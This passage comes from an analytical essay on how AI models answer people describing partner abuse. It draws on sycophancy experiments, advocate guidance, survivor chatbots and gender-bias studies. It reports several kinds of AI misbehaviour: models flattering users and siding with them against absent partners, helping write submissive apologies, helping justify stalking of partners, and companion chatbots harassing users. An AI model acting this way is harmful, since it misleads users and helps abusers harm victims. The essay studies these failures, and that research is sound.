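In the live chat, participants who received agreeable replies scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale for feeling right, and half a point lower for willingness to repair the relationship, than those who received disapproving ones. Neither a colder tone nor a label saying that the reply came from AI prevented this. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had received agreement. Participants still rated the agreeable replies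 as better and were more willing to return for more.

These are the best measurements of how a one-sided reply might damage an ordinary relationship, but they have limits. The studies compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from being criticized. They measured participants' intentions but did not check whether the real conflicts were resolved. Cheng and colleagues also chose low-stakes conflicts for the live chat to spare participants distress.

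The results would also mean something different for a woman who is being abused, who might be better off if she became surer that she was in the right and less willing to apologise. The drop in willingness to repair is a harm only if the user ought to repair something, and the assistant doesn't know whether they should.

### Whether agreement causes both errors

If an assistant always agrees with users, the number of errors it makes of each kind depends on what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 women write about their partners and 150 of them are being abused. Of the abused women, 90 accuse their partner and 60 blame themselves. Of the other 850 women, 255 are angry enough to call their partner abusive. An assistant that always agreed would miss 60 cases of abuse and give 255 false labels, so only about a quarter of the partners it labeled abusive would be abusive. HARK, at its published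 accuracy, would miss 30 cases and give about 43 false labels.

An assistant that asked good questions instead of agreeing could reduce both missed abuse and false labels. Always contradicting the user would be worse than agreeing. In this example, an assistant that did that would miss 90 cases and falsely label 595 men.

The evidence is stronger for the accusing user than for the self-blaming one. Social sycophancy covers both flattery and agreement, but a reply to a woman who blames herself can't flatter her and agree with her at the same time. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says they think they did something wrong and is told they did what was right for them. That reply contradicts the user but still flatters them. If the user is a woman apologising to a controlling partner, it may be what she needs to hear.

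If the assistant instead accepts her premise that she has upset him and must put it right, it will help her give in. In the apology-letter audit, five of the seven models did so in many of their replies. So whether sycophancy causes missed abuse seems to depend on whether the model protects her self-image or goes along with her request. No experiment with abused users has yet separated these two effects.

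### When the user is the abuser

The person describing an abusive relationship may be the abuser. Some abusers want technical help, and they may have written the 54 questions that researchers studying technology-facilitated abuse set aside. Others want sympathy, and some of them sincerely believe they are the victim.

The psychologist Jennifer Freyd coined the term DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender", for a common response to accusations. Suppose a woman tells her boyfriend to stop reading her messages. He denies reading them, calls her paranoid, and says her secrecy is destroying him. By the end of the conversation she may be comforting him. Sarah Harsey, Eileen Zurbriggen and Freyd (2017) asked students about a time they had confronted someone over a wrong. Those who had encountered more DARVO blamed themselves more. This is consistent with DARVO causing self-blame,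 but the survey can't show that it does.

Harsey and Freyd (2020) then tested how DARVO affects outsiders. In the first experiment, 316 people read about partner violence and the perpetrator's response to it. When that response used DARVO, readers found the victim less believable and more to blame, and thought the perpetrator less abusive. In the second experiment, with 360 people, those who first learned what DARVO was found the victim more believable and the perpetrator less believable than those who didn't.

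These experiments don't settle whether assistants should be taught to spot DARVO. Their stories always had a real perpetrator, so they don't show whether people who have learned about DARVO would also disbelieve someone falsely accused. An innocent man accused of reading his girlfriend's messages will also deny it, and he may well question her honesty and feel that he is the injured party. Deciding whether he has reversed the roles requires knowing who did what, which is what the couple dispute.

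An assistant is in an even worse position than those readers because it may hear only the reversal. Suppose a man writes, "My wife is abusive. She screams at me, she hides her phone, and last night she scratched my arm." She may be attacking him, and many men suffer violence from their partners. Or she may have scratched him while he was twisting the phone out of her hand. In that case, an assistant that agrees he is a victim misses his abuse and falsely labels her an abuser, as police do when they arrest the victim. He can also show her the reply as an outside opinion that she is the abuser. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

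The assistant could ask what happened just before the scratch. This question would not expose a careful liar. But a man who thinks he was entitled to the phone may say he was only trying to take it from her, because he sees nothing wrong with that.

One study suggests that models are too lenient with openly abusive requests when the target is a partner. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six AI systems to write messages justifying digital abuse such as stalking, harassment or threats. Four almost never refused, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than nine times in ten. The researchers then gave ChatGPT and Claude pairs of requests that were identical except that the target was a partner in one and a stranger or slight acquaintance in the other. Both systems complied several times as often when the target was a partner.

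The direction of the difference matters more than the exact multiples, because the researchers deliberately included more of the kinds of request that models had already failed to refuse. The tests also date from December 2025, and newer models have since been released. The cause is unclear. People have many innocent reasons to ask for help explaining themselves to a wife and few to ask for the same help with a stranger, so a model may have learned to treat the first kind of request as safe. When the researchers added a note that the request would be assessed under EU law on violence against women, all six systems refused almost everything. The models could therefore decline these requests, but didn't treat them as dangerous by default.

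Together with Anthropic's finding that Claude often sided against the absent person, this suggests that assistants may give too much benefit of the doubt both to users who accuse a partner and to users who want to mistreat one. Making assistants quicker to condemn the absent partner would not solve this, since that partner may be the victim.

### Describing behaviour without judging him

Some statements about the phone-checking would hold whatever the boyfriend might add, while others depend on facts or motives that only he could explain.

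| What the assistant might tell her | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "You're entitled to keep your messages private." | Nothing about him |
| "Reading them after you've asked him to stop is controlling." | Her account of what he did |
| "He does it to cut you off from your friends." | His motive |
| "He is an abuser." | A pattern of behaviour that two sentences can't establish |

The first two statements give her a standard to compare him with, and she can apply it better than the assistant can because she knows the rest of the story. They are also fairly safe if she is wrong about him or is herself the controlling partner. The third and fourth need evidence that she hasn't given. A clinical label such as "narcissist" needs even more evidence, and it doesn't help her understand whether she can refuse him.

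She may infer a verdict even if the assistant doesn't give one. When Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies for their experiments, readers often took them as approval. An angry woman might read a careful description of controlling behavior as agreement that he is abusive, while a woman who blames herself might take the lack of a verdict as a sign that all is well. The assistant can reduce this risk by saying that it has heard only her side and explaining what would change its view. For example, it might tell her that ten minutes of sulking is common, but that it would be much more worrying if she had stopped seeing friends to avoid his sulking.

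In the ELEPHANT tests, asking GPT-4o to give two opposite perspectives made it less likely to accept users' assumptions. Hearing her partner's side as well could help a woman who is furious about one bad evening. But presenting his side is risky if she has just written that she is afraid of him, because an invented defence of his behaviour could sound like the excuses he already makes. The assistant can instead consider his possible explanation privately and use it to choose a question to ask her.

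An assistant that hears only one side can still give firm warnings. If a user writes that her partner choked her, it can tell her plainly that she is in danger and help her find somewhere safe. Its advice depends on her account being true, but waiting for his version would expose her to far more harm than acting on hers. It can warn her without guessing at his motives or calling him a monster, and it can leave her to decide how she sees him.

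## What survivor advocates ask for, and their critics

The guidance that survivor advocates and health bodies write for helpers mostly asks them to believe what a woman reports, call controlling behaviour controlling, and leave the decisions to her. This differs from the common assumption that advocates want an assistant to call a relationship abusive on little evidence. An assistant could follow this guidance with the woman whose boyfriend checks her phone without deciding whether he is an abuser.

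### Belief, naming and self-determination

In 2014 the World Health Organization published a clinical handbook for health workers who see women subjected to partner or sexual violence. It teaches a simple form of help called LIVES: listen, inquire about needs and concerns, validate, enhance safety, and support. Validating means showing the woman that the worker understands and believes her, and assuring her that she is not to blame.

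Believing a woman in this sense means accepting her account of what happened. If she says that her boyfriend checks her phone and sulks, the worker accepts that he does. The worker need not accept her explanation for it, and sometimes shouldn't, since many abused women think the abuse is their own fault. The standard of evidence also depends on the consequences of believing her. A nurse who wrongly believes a patient has wasted some time and sympathy, while a judge who wrongly believes a witness may take away a father's children. So it is consistent for a clinic to believe her on evidence that a court would find too weak.

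Naming goes further because it applies a concept to the events she reports. As Chang and colleagues point out, the handbook lists controlling behaviours among the forms of partner violence. Its examples include insisting on knowing where a woman is at all times. The list sets no minimum frequency or duration, which is the nearest the guidance comes to a low threshold. An anxious man who had one bad week might qualify. A health worker can ask about the other weeks before naming it, but an assistant that answers straight away has only the list and her two sentences.

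Self-determination means that a woman chooses what help she gets. The handbook tells workers they don't have to persuade her to leave or to go to the police. Women's Aid similarly advises friends and relatives not to tell a woman to leave before she is ready.

Respecting a woman's self-determination can conflict with countering her partner's control. In the apology-letter audit, Chang and colleagues counted refusing to write the letter as protective, and argued that an advocate would help the woman think her request through and leave the decision with her. But suppose she thinks it through and still wants the letter, because he will be home at six and she needs a quiet evening. Respecting her decision would then mean helping her, while countering his control would mean refusing. An assistant could say that his demand is controlling, then help her write something brief to calm him without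 taking the blame or promising to share her location. This would still override her a little, because she asked for a letter that did both.

### Survivor-defined practice

*Safety Planning with Battered Women* (1998), by Jill Davies, Eleanor Lyon and Diane Monti-Catania, sets out a method for leaving decisions to the woman, which advocates now usually call survivor-defined practice. The advocate first asks how the woman sees her situation, including the risks she would face without her partner, such as losing her home or her right to stay in the country. The advocate then adds information she lacks, goes through the options with her and helps her carry out the one she chooses, which may be to stay.

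A woman who stays with an abusive partner may be preparing to leave. In Data & Society's *How AI Systems Can Misread Domestic Violence*, Hawra Rabaan, who interviewed Muslim women in the US and elsewhere about domestic violence, describes a woman who quietly saved money for years while appearing to put up with the abuse. A system that recorded only whether she had left would have wrongly classified her as in denial. Other women had both civil and religious marriages, and an abusive husband could agree to end one but refuse to end the other. An assistant might tell such a woman to get a divorce when she already had one.

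Rabaan also found that women seldom began with the word "violence". They described being kept from work or education, and gradually came to see this as harm, often by comparing their lives with other people's. This is one reason many advocates avoid imposing a label. A woman who isn't ready for the word "abuse" may defend her partner and stop talking. Her partner may also have spent years telling her what her experiences mean, and an advocate who does the same, even correctly, gives her another person to obey. The Gabby Petito Foundation's *AI Support for Relationship Abuse*, which introduces a chatbot for survivors, opens by telling readers they don't need a label to deserve support.

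The best evidence for letting survivors choose what help they get comes from a trial in Michigan. Cris Sullivan and Deborah Bybee (1999) randomly assigned 278 women leaving a shelter either to ten weeks of free help from a trained student advocate or to no extra help. Each woman with an advocate chose what to work on, such as housing or childcare. Over the next two years, 24% of these women experienced no further physical violence, compared with 11% of the others. By the third year the difference in violence had faded, though the women who had worked with advocates still reported a better quality of life. The trial can't separate the benefit of letting women choose from the benefit of several hours of practical help a week, which no chatbot reply provides.

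Women's judgement of their own danger also deserves weight. Arlene Weisz and colleagues (2000) found that survivors' predictions of further severe violence were more informative than most standard risk factors. But many of the murdered women in Campbell's study had not recognised their danger. Letting a woman decide whether to leave is therefore no reason to withhold information about danger. An assistant can tell a woman whose partner has choked her that this is a sign he might kill her, and still accept that she isn't leaving this week.

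### Universal education

Advocates have also developed a way to help abused women without first finding out which women are abused. Judy Chang and colleagues (2005) asked survivors how doctors should bring up partner violence. The women wanted doctors to explain why they were asking, and to offer information whether or not a patient disclosed abuse.

Futures Without Violence, an American charity, used this idea to develop a three-step approach for clinics called CUES, which stands for confidentiality, universal education and empowerment, and support.

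1. The clinician sees the patient alone and explains, before discussing relationships, what the clinician would have to report.
2. The clinician gives her two small cards about healthy and unhealthy relationships, saying that every patient gets them and that the second is for a friend.
3. If she says that something is wrong, the clinician suggests ways to reduce the harm and offers to connect her with an advocate.

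The cards are useful without anyone being classified. A woman whose partner interferes with her contraception can learn about methods he won't notice without telling anyone why she wants one. A woman in a happy relationship spends a minute reading the card and may pass the information on to her sister. The spare card also lets a frightened woman say the information is for somebody else.

Elizabeth Miller and colleagues tested interventions of this kind in three trials. Two measured reproductive coercion, which includes pressuring a partner to become pregnant and sabotaging her contraception.

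| Trial | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2011 | 906 women at four family planning clinics | Among women with recent partner violence, 71% lower odds of pressure to become pregnant |
| California, 2015 | About 1,000 students at 11 school health centres | No significant gain in recognising abuse, intending to intervene or knowing where to find help |
| Pennsylvania, 2016 | 3,687 women at 25 family planning clinics | No overall fall in partner violence or reproductive coercion; better knowledge of services |

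The 2011 result comes from a subgroup in a small pilot, and the much larger trial did not find the same effect among women overall. In the larger trial, women who had faced several forms of reproductive coercion at the start reported less of it a year later. This fits the pilot, but such subgroup findings often arise by chance. In the American screening trial described earlier, women who received only a list of services were no healthier a year later than women who received nothing. Universal education seems to teach some people where to find help, but there is little evidence that it reduces violence.

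Its main advantage is that it reaches women who would have answered "no" to a screening question, with almost no burden on anyone else. Informing everyone is the better choice under those conditions, according to the earlier calculation. An assistant could use it whenever someone asks about a partner. After answering the question, it might add that many people find it hard to tell worry from control, that being afraid to say no is a good sign of control, and that a hotline will talk this over with anyone, including a friend who is unsure.

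This approach leaves her to judge whether the relationship is abusive. If she is certain that her boyfriend is only worried about her, she may decide that the information is meant for other women. A clinic gives the card to everybody, so having one proves nothing. If he reads her phone, though, she can't explain the information away like that, because he can scroll up and see what she asked.

### Mandatory reporting

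The first step of CUES exists because some disclosures trigger a report that the woman can't stop. Many American states require clinicians to tell the police about certain injuries, such as gunshot wounds. In the 1990s California extended the duty to injuries from partner violence, whether or not the patient agreed.

Women were divided over whether doctors should have to report abuse. Michael Rodriguez and colleagues (2001) surveyed 1,218 women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania. Among those whom a partner had abused in the past year, 56% supported mandatory reporting, compared with 71% of the other women. Most of the abused women who opposed it wanted doctors to report only with the patient's consent, and 8% of all the abused women wanted doctors never to report.

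Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) found more harm when they surveyed 2,462 survivors recruited through the National Domestic Violence Hotline, the main American helpline for partner abuse. More than a third had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report. Most of those whose disclosure had led to a report said it had made things worse. Women whom a report had rescued would have had less reason to contact a hotline, so the survey probably overstates how often reports go wrong. That bias doesn't explain away the women who stayed silent, though, and emergency department studies can't count women who never came in.

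Most of the abused women in Rodriguez's study supported mandatory reporting. Requiring the patient's consent would give them less than they wanted, but it would meet the objection of most of the women who opposed it. WHO recommends against mandatory reporting of partner violence to the police, and advises health workers to offer to report it if the woman wants. Kentucky adopted a similar rule in 2017. Professionals there who suspect partner abuse of an adult must give the victim information about services, and must report to the police if the victim asks.

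General-purpose assistants don't normally report partner abuse to the police, but a user who doesn't know this might leave out the incident that would show she was in danger. Before asking whether she is afraid, an assistant could tell her what happens to her answer, as far as it knows. It should not promise confidentiality, because it can't guarantee it.

### What advocates want from AI

In its guide for survivors, the American network NNEDV lets survivors decide whether to use AI at all. Its guidance for advocates, *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services*, is much stricter. It tells services never to use an unspecialised chatbot in place of a human advocate, and warns that false reassurance from a chatbot could delay a survivor in seeking help. It also says that a survivor must be free to refuse, and to change her mind later, even if an advocate only wants to use AI to translate her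 document.

The same guide calls it "dangerous and unethical" to use AI to evaluate a survivor's level of risk or decide how urgently she needs help. The researchers Kate Butterby and Nancy Lombard ask for nearly the opposite. One of their conditions for a safe chatbot is that it quickly identifies how much danger the user is in, so that it can direct her to emergency help (summarised in Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence*).

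Much of this disagreement is about what the assessment is for. NNEDV is worried about a score that puts a woman at the back of a queue for a shelter. If a chatbot responds to the word "choked" by giving her an emergency number, she loses nothing. But this distinction doesn't remove the problem entirely, because giving urgent warnings to some users implies that the others can wait.

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on violence against women and girls, focuses more on abuse that chatbots take part in than on how they label relationships. It describes companion chatbots that sexually harass users unprompted, chatbots that give personalised help with stalking, and role-plays of rape and incest. It comes closest to missed abuse when it describes chatbots that normalise abuse by agreeing with misogynistic statements. The report blames design that rewards agreement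 with the user, and calls for mandatory risk assessments and a criminal offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm.

McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half of the 12 were about one companion app, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. The case for regulation therefore rests more on examples and companies' own policies than on measured rates of harm. A law that punished companies for agreeing with abusers could push them towards siding with every accuser, unless someone measured false labels as well.

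Foriest, Ajmani and De Choudhury ask whether AI gives women the words that Fricker thought they needed. Their paper at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, examines the concepts that generative AI offers women describing partner violence. Rabaan's interviews suggest why this could matter. Her participants had looked for such concepts through search engines, but found legal information too general to use and mostly patriarchal readings of their religion. Rabaan wants an AI system to present competing interpretations, express uncertainty and let a woman return to the question over time. This would introduce her to the idea of control without insisting that it describes her relationship.

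### Chatbots built for survivors

Some advocates have built their own tools. The National Domestic Violence Hotline adopted Ruth, made by a non-profit called the Parasol Cooperative, after a five-week trial on its website. The Hotline had expected fewer than 900 chats and got nearly 8,000, averaging about ten user messages each. According to the Hotline, 78% of users indicated that the replies were helpful. One user had been too afraid to talk to a person about her feelings. The Hotline presents Ruth as an addition to its live advocates, for people who can't safely reach one or aren't ready to.

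The demand is good evidence that many people want to ask without speaking to anyone. The ratings are weaker evidence that the answers were safe, because a user who can tell that a reply was kind still can't notice a missing warning she had never heard of. When experts graded replies about abuse through technology, Ruth and Aimee did no better than general-purpose models. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* explains that Ruth runs on Claude and Aimee on GPT, which makes this result less surprising. Alternatives are also scarce. The researchers knew of only three US clinics that specialise in this kind of abuse.

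Marcantonio and colleagues judged general-purpose models more favorably. In the studies they reviewed, which appeared before mid-2025, these models seemed to answer questions about partner and sexual violence accurately. But a model may well define coercive control correctly and still give poor advice about a phone with spyware on it.

Aimee's founder, Anne Wintemute, told Nonprofit Quarterly that one user preferred it to human advocates, who can be rushed. Wintemute also acknowledged that Aimee had given out wrong phone numbers, which her team corrected when users complained. Some users who call a wrong number may not complain, so errors could go uncorrected. Some chatbots for domestic violence survivors also lack a privacy policy, including 16 of 36 in an audit cited by Chang and colleagues.

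*Resisting Humanization* (2026) recounts that Chayn, a charity that supports survivors online, took its chatbot, Little Window, offline in April 2020 after reading the chatbot's logs. Many distressed users believed they were talking to a person, although the site told them otherwise. Chayn's newer AI tool helps people ask websites to remove intimate images published without their consent. The tool doesn't converse, and its task doesn't require anyone to judge a relationship.

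Advocates also disagree about funding. Aimee Says, the company behind Aimee, promotes AI as a way to expand victim services without increasing programme costs. That prospect worries some of the survivors' allies. Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, explored survivors' views of a proposed chatbot, including their fears about safety and privacy. They concluded that it could be an innovative help to survivors, but could harm them if governments funded it instead of work to prevent abuse. A chatbot's value therefore depends partly on what it replaces. A woman who would otherwise ask nobody has more to gain from Ruth than one whose local service has just lost its night staff.

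### Fairness to the accused partner

Some critics object that "believe her" prejudges a man who has had no chance to answer. Advocates can reply that they have no power over him. They work for one person, as a defence lawyer does, and other institutions hear his side before anyone punishes him.

This reply is sound for a shelter worker, but a general-purpose assistant may talk to both partners separately. It can believe both if each says the other checks their phone, but not if each says the other threw the first punch. A service can avoid this conflict by helping only one partner, whereas an assistant usually doesn't know that it has talked to both.

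When a woman says her partner is abusive, an assistant can still rely on her account for help that mainly affects her. It can help her plan a safe night or find an advocate without establishing what he did. If she wants a message telling his employer that he is an abuser, believing her is not enough, because the message is meant to make other people act against him. The assistant could instead help her write, in her own name, what she saw and when, without calling him an abuser. Critics are right that believing her doesn't justify every kind of help, but it clearly justifies most of what advocates ask for.

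### Male victims

Organisations for male victims, such as Britain's ManKind Initiative, object that policy and services treat partner violence as something men do to women. There is evidence that this affects the help men get. Emily Douglas and Denise Hines (2011) surveyed 302 American men who sought help after violence from a female partner. The men reported their best experiences with friends, family, doctors and therapists, and their worst with domestic violence services. They volunteered for the survey, so their experiences may have been unusually bad. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) cites other research in which expectations about masculinity kept men from seeking help.

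Advocates reply that women suffer more of the severe and controlling violence, and that some men who present themselves as victims are abusers. Respect, the charity that runs Britain's Men's Advice Line, trains workers to find out who is doing what to whom. This precaution is sensible, but unfair if services apply it only to men. An advocate who believes every woman at once but questions every man first is using two standards of evidence, and would need to justify the difference by the base rates and the costs of error. A man's account deserves a hearing whether or not a difference between the sexes could justify different thresholds. AI models may also be less likely to recognise male victims.

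### Couple therapists and critics of policing

Therapists who treat situational violence accept that joint counselling is dangerous when one partner controls the other, but argue that advocates' warnings against it also keep couples who fight and want to stop from getting it. Many American states' standards for treating violent partners discourage or forbid seeing couples together.

Advocates answer that the two kinds of couple are hard to tell apart, because a frightened woman may say in front of her partner that she isn't frightened. For this reason, therapists in Sandra Stith's programme interviewed the partners separately before accepting them, and the men and women spent the first six weeks in separate groups. Even after joint sessions began, each partner could speak to a therapist alone before and after. An assistant that recommends couples counselling on the basis of one message leaves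 out the precautions that made it safe. It could suggest that the woman see a counsellor by herself first, which is useful advice for either kind of couple.

Other critics come from within the movement against domestic violence. Leigh Goodmark, a law professor who has represented survivors, argues in *Decriminalizing Domestic Violence* (2018) that decades of relying on arrest and prosecution have done survivors much harm for little proven benefit. In a 2015 survey by the National Domestic Violence Hotline, about a quarter of women who had called the police over partner abuse said they would not call again. Defenders of policing reply that an officer can stop an attack in progress, which housing aid can't, and that some survivors want their partners prosecuted.

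The dispute bears on whether an assistant should tell users to call the police by default. That can be bad advice for a woman who has no right to stay in the country, or whom officers arrested last time, even though it seems cautious. Wintemute says her team trained Aimee to work out which emergency service is available and, if a user can't call 911, to ask whom else she could call. A general-purpose assistant could ask the same thing. But if a man is breaking down the door, it should give her the emergency number first.

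Some of these critics also want help for the person using violence. When Lisa Nitsch of House of Ruth Maryland, a domestic violence service, proposed a hotline for such people, colleagues told her that she was hand-holding abusers and that people would die, according to Briefly's *A New Domestic Violence Hotline Aims to Stop People from Doing Harm*. General-purpose assistants already receive messages from people who frighten their partners. A man who writes that he keeps checking his girlfriend's phone and hates himself for it is disclosing behavior that she may never tell anyone about. Advice on how to stop could help them both, as long as it doesn't begin by assuring him that he is only insecure.

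## Whether the threshold should be the same for everyone

Suppose a man sends the same message about his girlfriend, who checks his phone and sulks when he sees his friends. An assistant might answer him differently than it would answer a woman, for three reasons. It might require a higher probability of abuse before it warns a man, which is a different decision threshold. Its questions might be worse at detecting abuse of men, which is a difference in accuracy. Or it might apply a different norm and treat phone-checking as less wrong when a woman does it. Each problem needs a different remedy, but it is rarely possible to tell from the replies alone which one caused the difference.

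### The gender-swap study

In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues tested how gender affects AI judgements of abuse. They took 475 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum, each with an identifiable victim and perpetrator, and rewrote every post for four gender pairings, changing the pronouns, names and family terms but not the events. They then asked four AI models whether each version described intimate partner violence (IPV). The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the table gives the share of "yes" answers.

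| Victim and partner | Grok 3 | GPT | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a male partner | 19.7% | 16.2% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Man with a female partner | 16.4% | 12.2% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Woman with a female partner | 16.1% | 14.8% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Man with a male partner | 19.9% | 17.1% | 35.5% | 36.3% |

(The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5o in one table and GPT-4o in another.)

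The choice of model affected the results more than the couple's gender did. Grok and GPT flagged intimate partner violence in roughly 12% to 20% of the stories, while Gemini and Llama flagged it in about 31% to 40%.

Prama and colleagues conclude that the models play down women's abuse of men. They report that every model had lower odds of answering "yes" when the perpetrator was female, ranging from 0.50 times the odds for a male perpetrator (GPT) to 0.83 times (Gemini). But these figures apply only when the victim is a man, so they compare abuse by his girlfriend with abuse by his boyfriend. When the victim is a woman, the published results imply that a female perpetrator lowered the odds with Grok, barely changed them with GPT and raised them by about half with Llama.

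A more useful comparison is between a man abused by a woman and a woman abused by a man. The odds of a "yes" were about 44% lower for the man with GPT and 25% lower with Grok, but almost the same for both with Gemini and Llama. However, Llama identified an intent to exert power and control in 32% of the stories about a woman with a male partner, but in only 22% when the genders were reversed. It might therefore detect that a man is being mistreated but miss that he is being controlled.

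The published table also contains an apparent error. Gemini's figures for female and male couples are identical to two decimal places in all ten categories. Its odds ratios also imply equal odds for both, so the duplication was probably in the underlying data and not just a typing error in the table. Gemini's results for same-sex couples are therefore unreliable, as is its 0.83, which depends on them.

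No experts judged the posts, so the study can show that a model is inconsistent but not which of its answers is right. If GPT says "yes" to the woman's version of a story and "no" to the man's, it may have missed abuse against him or falsely labelled her partner. The same is true of the gap between models. If experts had found IPV in 40% of the posts, GPT would have missed more than half of the cases. If they had found it in 15%, at least half of Llama's "yes" answers would have been false labels. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the models ran on a setting that makes their answers vary.

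### Whose gender changes the answer

Larger studies of ordinary disputes find that models tend to favour women. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" for the same four pairings and gave them to four models. Switching one person's gender changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. Making the writer a woman cut the odds of blaming the writer by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

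In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to repay the cost. All four models sided with him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Changing the partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a heterosexual one, which might itself have changed the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 disputes that weren't between romantic partners. The odds of blame were still about two to four times as high when the other person was a woman. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) had found a similar order in older models, which favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men.

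The bias also affects people who describe their own bad behaviour. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to behaviour such as controlling a partner's money or invading their privacy. In the scenarios about couples, ten models put the whole blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women who did the same thing. Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies and could often tell the user's gender from them, so its bias may have affected the gap. Still, a woman who admits to reading her boyfriend's messages every night may get sympathy for her insecurity when she needs to hear that she is controlling him.

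A developer can't assume that its own model shares this bias. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse a man, or a woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six rated abusing the man as more acceptable. Three gave the same answer for both genders, but two always strongly disagreed that the abuse was acceptable and one always strongly agreed. The question is far removed from relationship advice, but the variety of answers is a good reason to test each model separately.

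### Screening questions put to men

Lower accuracy would be a problem even for an unbiased assistant. Feltner and colleagues found only one study that had tested screening questionnaires on men alone. *Male victims of partner violence* (2006) recruited patients in an American emergency department and compared two short questionnaires, HITS (hurt, insult, threaten and scream) and the Partner Violence Screen, with the Conflict Tactics Scale. Of the 116 men the researchers approached, 53 completed every questionnaire.

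HITS caught 30% of the psychological abuse and the Partner Violence Screen caught 35%. Each caught 46% of the physical abuse. In studies of women, the same two questionnaires caught between 65% and 78% of past-year abuse. (One of the review's tables gives 71% as the top figure for men, but the original study gives 45%.)

The sample is far too small to show how well the questions work for men. Only about 11 men in it had been physically assaulted, so 46% is about five men, and the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 77%. The Conflict Tactics Scale may also have counted acts that the men thought too minor to mention.

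If the estimate is roughly right, a man's denial that he is being abused is weaker evidence than a woman's. Suppose there is a 15% chance that each is being abused. A negative result on HITS would lower the chance to about 5% for her but only to about 10% for him. Changing the decision threshold wouldn't make the questions better at finding abused men. The assistant could ask him about particular acts and their consequences, and should be slower to take "no" as reassurance. Nobody has run a screening trial in men, so we also don't know whether detecting abuse would help them.

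### Gender as a base rate

The argument for counting gender as evidence is that women more often experience severe violence, sexual violence and fear of a partner. Ignoring a real difference can itself be unfair, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. When a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the man is usually more likely to become violent later, so a risk score that ignores gender can overstate the woman's risk and lead a judge to treat her too harshly. Wisconsin uses gender-specific scores for this reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour estimating risk as accurately as possible, using gender if it helps, and then applying the same threshold to everyone.

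*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that models forced to treat groups identically may make serious factual errors. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) also argues for recognising differences, but cautions that doing so in the wrong situation becomes unfair discrimination.

The argument against using the same threshold for everyone is that some victims would have to offer more proof than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of the women and 10% of the men who write to an assistant about a partner are being abused, and that the assistant calls a relationship abusive when the probability of abuse passes 50%. A woman's story would have to be 5.7 times as common in abusive relationships as in others, while a man's would have to be 9 times as common. An abused man would need evidence about 1.6 times as strong as an abused woman would, because abuse is less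 common among the men who write in than among the women.

The discount could also sustain itself. If men seldom report abuse, surveys and police records will understate how often men are abused. An assistant that relied on those sources would recognise fewer abused men, and some of the men it missed might then give up looking for help.

The details of a story soon matter more than the writer's gender. The next table combines the same invented base rates with the earlier likelihood ratios, on the assumption that each sign is equally informative for both sexes.

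| What the assistant learns | Chance of abuse, woman | Chance of abuse, man |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 15% | 10% |
| The partner is jealous | 36% | 26% |
| A "yes" on HARK | 74% | 64% |
| The partner has strangled the user | 95% | 92% |

Gender doesn't change the response in any of these rows. Even before hearing any details, the assistant has enough reason to ask a man or a woman about fear (illustrative threshold 1%) and to mention a hotline (2%). For both, it would call the relationship abusive only after a "yes" on HARK or a report of strangulation. Gender could change the decision only in a narrow band around the threshold, where the assistant would usually learn more from asking another question than from knowing the user's gender.

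The invented five-point gap may not exist either. Feltner and colleagues report that about 7% of American women and 7% of American men experienced some form of IPV in the past year. By that broad definition, gender does not help predict abuse. It does help when the definition requires severe violence or fear, but an assistant can ask about those directly. If a man says he is afraid to go home, the assistant has little reason to discount his fear because fewer men than women are afraid.

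A separate argument is that the threshold itself should be lower for women, because missed abuse is on average more dangerous for them and the threshold depends on how much harm a miss does. But choking, weapons and threats to kill are better signs than gender of how much danger a particular person is in. A developer who used gender instead of asking about these would be too slow to warn some men in great danger. Until someone measures the rates among people who write to assistants, the safer policy is to use the same threshold for men and women and ask both about fear, injury and what happens when they refuse.

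### Why the error rates can't all match

Even with one threshold, an assistant may treat two groups unequally by some reasonable measure of fairness. The same problem arose with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

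Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because an imperfect test can't equalise every measure when base rates differ. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

For example, suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and is used on two groups of 1,000 people, one with 300 abused people and the other with 100.

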